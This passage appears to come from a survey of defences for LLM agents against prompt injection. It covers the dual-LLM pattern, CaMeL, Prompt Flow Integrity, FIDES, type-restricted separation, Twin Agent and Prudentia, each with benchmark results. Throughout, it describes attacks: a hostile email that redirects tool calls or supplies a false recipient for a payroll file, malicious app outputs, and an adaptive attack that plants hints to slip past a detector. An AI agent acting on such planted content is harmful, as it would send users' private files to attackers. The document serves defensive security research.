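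Reports from real use suggest that they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts may also show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, so even a careful user cannot make a good decision.

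A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts by letting the agent act freely within fixed limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The user then has more time to consider each remaining request. But the limits must be right, because nobody reviews what the agent does inside them.

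## Splitting an AI agent by privilege and tracking untrusted data

A sandbox limits the whole agent, so it has to permit everything the task may need. If Alice wants her assistant to send files by email, the sandbox must allow this, and a stranger may then exploit the same permission through a message. Some researchers therefore divide the agent itself, as OpenSSH's developers divided their server. One part reads the stranger's text, and another chooses the actions.

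### One agent that reads and acts

Suppose Alice tells her assistant: "Find the accountant's address in the latest email and send her the payroll file." An undivided agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads Alice's request and calls the tool that fetches email.
2. The harness adds the text of the email to the context window.
3. The model reads the whole window and calls the tool that sends email, filling in an address and a file.

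A hostile email can interfere with step 3 in two ways. It can change the agent's control flow, meaning which tools it calls and in what order, for instance by telling it to forward the whole inbox. Or it can keep the same steps but change the data flow, meaning the values that pass between them, for instance by giving the attacker's address as the accountant's. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this second kind of attack data injection. Such an email doesn't need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions may miss it.

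### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. The privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Between them is the controller, an ordinary program that stores the untrusted text and gives the privileged model only a name for it. Alice's task would go like this:

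1. The privileged model, which has seen only Alice's request, asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model that $VAR1 is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for the accountant's address in $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks to send the payroll file to $VAR2. The controller puts in the stored address and sends the file.

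The email cannot add a tool call because its text never reaches the model that chooses the calls. This guarantee depends on the controller, not on how well either model was trained. But it covers only control flow. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in step 4, and the controller will then send the payroll file there. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw two years later.

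Willison published no tests of the pattern and called it "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a later feature that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. A hijacked quarantined model can also write an answer that tricks the user into copying private data into an attacker's website.

Splitting an agent by privilege does little good if the privileged part reads whatever the other part returns. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, ran each app in its own isolated environment, but a central model read the apps' outputs to decide what to do next. Li, Mallick and colleagues showed in *ACE* that a malicious app could use its output to control that decision.

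However, blocking all untrusted data can prevent an agent from doing its work. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict division on programming tasks in which an agent has to fix a bug reported by a stranger. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks because the model that could change the code had no access to the bug report.

### A program written before anyone opens the email

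Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes in detail, deals with the false address. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's task, the program might be:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address",
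                                email, type=EmailAddress)
file = get_file("payroll")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. It tags each value with its source and the people who may read it, and copies these tags to any value computed from it. CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to objects, these tags describe data.

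Here the interpreter tags the email as untrusted, and the address gets the same tag because it came from the email. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the address is on Alice's list, the interpreter sends the file. Otherwise, it can prompt her for approval, so an attacker who supplies an unknown address can't get the file unless she agrees.

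A hostile email could instead give Bob's address, which is also on Alice's list. A rule that checks only for trusted recipients would let the file go to Bob, who isn't allowed to see it. To prevent this, the policy must check that the recipient is one of the people allowed to read the payroll file. CaMeL's tags make such a rule possible, but its developers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain the policies, and that people who receive too many questions stop reading them. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and is still nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

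The division also helps protect privacy. The privileged model must be good at planning, so it may run on a provider's servers, but it receives only the user's request. A smaller model on the user's own machine could read the private emails.

Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an undivided agent, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9%. They gave the privileged model three attempts to write a working program instead of the usual ten, which they say explains why CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the roughly 35% its developers reported. Even at 35%, CaMeL would complete far fewer tasks than the undivided agent.

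One reason is that the privileged model has to write the program without reading the email. Suppose the email reads, "My address has changed, and the new one is in the shared contacts folder." A person would look in the folder, but the program only looks for an address in the email, so it fails unless the model included a step for this case. If the model read the email to revise the program, it would be exposed to the untrusted text.

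ACE also plans from the user's request alone, but it treats the tools' descriptions as untrusted, while most of these designs trust them. A model first writes an abstract plan with steps such as "read a file" and "send an email". The system then matches the steps to installed apps and checks that the flows of information are permitted before running anything. A malicious app therefore cannot use its description to add steps to the abstract plan. ACE stopped all the attacks in two standard collections and completed more than 80% of the tasks in a test of tool use.

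### Asking the user about a value's source

Prompt Flow Integrity, a design by Kim and colleagues, lets the user decide what to do about a suspicious value. Like Willison's controller, it replaces untrusted text with a reference, such as #DATA1. The part of the agent that reads the text gets its own access token for services such as email and cloud storage, which grants no permissions by default. The email service itself would therefore refuse a request from that part to send mail, even if the untrusted text had caused the model to make it.

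When Alice's assistant tries to send the payroll file to #DATA1, the system detects that a privileged action is about to use an untrusted value. It shows Alice the address, the email it came from, and how the agent would use the address. She can trust the source once, always or never. The system raises this alert without consulting a language model, so an attacker cannot prevent the alert by manipulating one.

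The design can also handle the task that a fixed program cannot. If Bob asks the agent to install software by following a website's instructions, the trusted part may request the instructions themselves. The system shows them to Bob and passes them to the trusted part only if he says he trusts them.

Kim and colleagues combined task completion and resistance to attack into a single score. On AgentDojo, their design scored 55.67%, compared with 27.84% for an undivided agent. On a set of operating-system tasks, it scored 67.79%, compared with 2.63%. No attack succeeded against it in either test. In daily use, protection against a false address depends on the user's attention, because Alice would get the same kind of alert for the accountant's real address and may not remember what that address is.

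### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the privileged model read untrusted text but takes away some of the model's authority afterwards. Every value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that lists the people who may read it. A value computed from several others takes the join of their labels, as in Denning's lattice. For example, if Alice, Bob and the accountant may read one document and only Alice and the accountant may read another, only Alice and the accountant may read a summary of both.

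The context window has a label too, which covers everything the model has read. If an untrusted email entered the window directly, everything the model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. This is label creep in a severe form, because an agent may read an email in its first step and need its full authority in all the others. FIDES slows the creep by hiding a value in a variable whenever reading it would raise the window's label. The model sees the trusted parts of a tool's result, such as a timestamp, with variable names in place of the rest. It can then do one of three things with a variable:

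- pass it to another tool unread
- have a quarantined model answer a question about it, with the answer going into a new variable
- read it, which makes the whole context window untrusted

Before each tool call, FIDES checks a policy based on the labels. A trusted-action policy requires that the decision to make the call, and any argument that matters, come from trusted data. A permitted-flow policy requires that every recipient be allowed to read what the agent is sending. Suppose the payroll file's label lists Alice and the accountant as readers:

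| Address in the email | Trusted-action policy, including the recipient | Permitted-flow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's | refuse | allow |
| Bob's | refuse | refuse |
| Attacker's | refuse | refuse |

The trusted-action policy blocks even the right address, because it came from an email. The permitted-flow policy gives the right result in all three cases, because the file's label determines who may receive it. But someone must already have put the accountant on the list. For a new accountant, the system cannot distinguish the true address from a false one.

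### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove a secrecy guarantee, called explicit secrecy, that is weaker than noninterference. Let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data. Whenever two sets of stored data *d*₁ and *d*₂ look the same to an outsider, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also look the same to the outsider. This means that secret values do not get copied into public places.

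The proof does not cover what an outsider can learn from the sequence of calls the agent makes. Suppose Alice tells the assistant to send the accountant a standard greeting if Bob has had more than ten sick days. The greeting contains no medical data, but its arrival reveals that Bob has had more than ten. This is one of Denning's implicit flows. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent them because full noninterference would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The proof also does not cover timing leaks.

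### How many tasks FIDES completes

The main test used AgentDojo's 97 tasks and the model GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had wrongly scored as successes:

| Agent | Policy enforced | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | no | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
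| Undivided, with labels | yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | no | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy check produced the zeros, with or without hidden variables. Hiding variables mainly let the agent complete more tasks under the policy, about 50% on average instead of 42%. An undivided agent with no policy averaged 84%, so the security measures still lowered completion by about 34 percentage points. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names, which a better model does less often. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

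Other losses follow from the policy itself. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on data that the agent must read before it can decide what to do. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES correctly blocks the agent from scheduling a payment once it has read the file. The agent also sometimes lost authority unnecessarily. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels it did not need, which made the rest of its work untrusted.

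The zeros are partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company cannot do for attacks not yet written. Their labelling is still much fairer than the ring design's, because it covers the whole body of every email and not just the malicious sentence. The benchmark policies also did not require trusted arguments, so the results provide little evidence about false addresses.

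### Numbers and choices instead of text

A privileged model that has to react to a stranger's message may need only a small part of what it contains. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, choices from a fixed list, and combinations of these, but not free text. The privileged model can then adapt its plan to what the quarantined model has found, which a program fixed in advance cannot do.

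For Alice's task, the quarantined model could choose an entry from her address book. If the book has 40 entries, a hostile email can influence which of those 40 people gets the file, but it cannot introduce an outside address. The choice carries at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information. If the accountant isn't in the book, the system has to pass the address as an unread variable, and a hostile email could again supply a false one.

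Willison describes a similar pattern for an agent that sends this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is one of those invoices. A malicious file can affect whether it is sent, but not whether any other file is.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the idea:

| Agent | What crosses the division | Attacks: undivided → divided | Tasks completed: undivided → divided |
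|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | A list of time slots | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing bugs | Type of bug, size of repair, file and line numbers | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The method did not hurt performance on tasks where a few numbers could represent everything that mattered. Bug reports are harder to reduce to categories and line numbers, because the plain-language explanation often points to the cause. The researchers needed considerable testing to find a suitable format for bug reports, and each new kind of task would require the same work. They describe the overhead of running at least two agents as significant but do not quantify it.

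The design guarantees that sentences from untrusted sources never reach the privileged model. Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers cannot carry instructions, which is convincing for a score from 0 to 10. But a list of numbers of unlimited length could spell out a sentence in character codes, so a careful designer would also limit the list's length and the range of its values.

An attacker can also lie within the permitted format. The shopping agent takes the median of the review scores, so one dishonest review has little effect. But a seller who wrote most of the reviews could raise the median. A false bug report could direct a coding agent to the wrong file and waste its time.

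FIDES can use the same idea by adding a value's type to its label. A policy might then refuse a string from an untrusted source but accept a yes-or-no answer, because the source controls only one bit of that answer. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their main tests.

### Short hints

Some of the same researchers later relaxed the ban on free text. Twin Agent, which they published in July 2026, has an Explore Agent that reads untrusted text and a Safe Agent that acts. The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done, so it does not have to summarise the whole bug report. It sends only a short hint, usually limited to 100 characters, about what the Safe Agent needs for its next step. Another language model blocks hints that look like attacks.

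This design has no formal guarantee. It relies on the observation that recent models are hard to fool with a short message, and even harder if the message must also get past the detector. A 100-character hint can carry up to about 650 bits, over a hundred times as much as a choice from Alice's address book.

Results on the standard attacks were good:

| Test and model | Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
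|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| | Strict division | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 0% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undivided | 41.5% | 61.9% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 30.9% |
| | Twin Agent | 0.1% | 62.9% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 3.3% | 95.0% |

Twin Agent was nearly as useful as the undivided agent overall, although it completed only 66.7% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undivided agent. It also cost about twice as much to run on the bug-fixing tasks.

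Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They searched for hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, then put an instruction in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them. In a separate test, the Explore Agent followed the instruction every time, a failure the design allows for. In the full test, the detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of 232 cases, and in 11 of these (4.7% of the total) the Safe Agent carried out the attack.

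They reran the 11 cases five times each, saw no attack succeed, and concluded that the earlier failures were random. The reruns offer limited reassurance, because all 55 would pass about 7% of the time even if each had a 4.7% chance of failure. An attacker who can file many bug reports also doesn't need any particular one to work reliably.

A length limit helps against an attack that needs a long argument, but it would not help much with Alice's task, because a false address fits into 100 characters and does not look like an instruction. The Safe Agent would need a separate check on the recipient, such as the reader list in FIDES.

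### Fewer requests for approval

Counting only the tasks an agent finishes by itself understates how useful the stricter designs are, because an agent can ask the user when a policy blocks an action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, that the fair comparison is with an agent that asks before every action with consequences, since many products work that way. They measured how often each kind of agent would have to ask.

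Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and uses the same checks, but it also gives the model the policies and the current label of its context window, so the model can plan around them. Before the model reads an untrusted variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues call this strategic variable expansion. It discourages the agent from giving up its authority needlessly, as FIDES did with the list of channels.

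Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. Suppose an email contains ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and it has to request approval ten times. If the user endorses the email first, the agent needs to ask only once.

These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

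| Agent | Approval requests over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Undivided, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

FIDES accounted for most of the fall in requests on this model. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 requests to FIDES's 36.8 but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). In a separate test with simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The tasks in that test were posting comments and voting for posts, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text.

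The figures are based on the assumption that people approve what they should and refuse attacks, which Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt. Fewer requests may help users concentrate, but an endorsement is a bigger decision than a single approval. If Alice endorses a long email and overlooks one hostile line, the agent can act on that line with full authority and without asking again. For the payroll file, asking her to approve the one message would be safer, because the request can show her the exact address. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work.

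### The Rule of Two

A developer who cannot track every value can use a rule of thumb from web browsers. The Rule of Two, as Kim and colleagues state it, permits a component to have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted data.
- Its implementation is unsafe.
- It has high privilege.

In a browser, an unsafe implementation usually means code in a language that allows memory errors. For an agent, it makes sense to count the language model as unsafe, because nobody can guarantee that it will treat data only as data. The model may then process untrusted data or have high privilege, but not both, and Willison's two-model pattern follows from this restriction.

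The rule against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent is closely related. Both rules depend on what a component can do, not on what it does in a particular task, which makes them easy to check but only rough approximations of information-flow control. The agent rule prohibits Alice's assistant altogether, whereas FIDES could let the assistant send the file to an accountant on the reader list and block it from sending the file to anyone else.

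The agent version can also be too permissive. It allows an assistant to read strangers' emails and write to outsiders as long as the assistant has no access to private data. A hostile email could still make that assistant send insulting messages in Alice's name.

### What is in use

Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. FIDES labels each piece of content, carries the labels through tool calls and checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft's documentation lists public and private secrecy labels, and one tied to a user's identity. The company released FIDES as an experimental feature, so developers must opt in, and they still have to supply sensible labels and policies.

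Microsoft reported that most agents in production relied on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. Others depend on the user to approve actions. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools without asking, but Kolluri and colleagues report that it requests approval for the rest.
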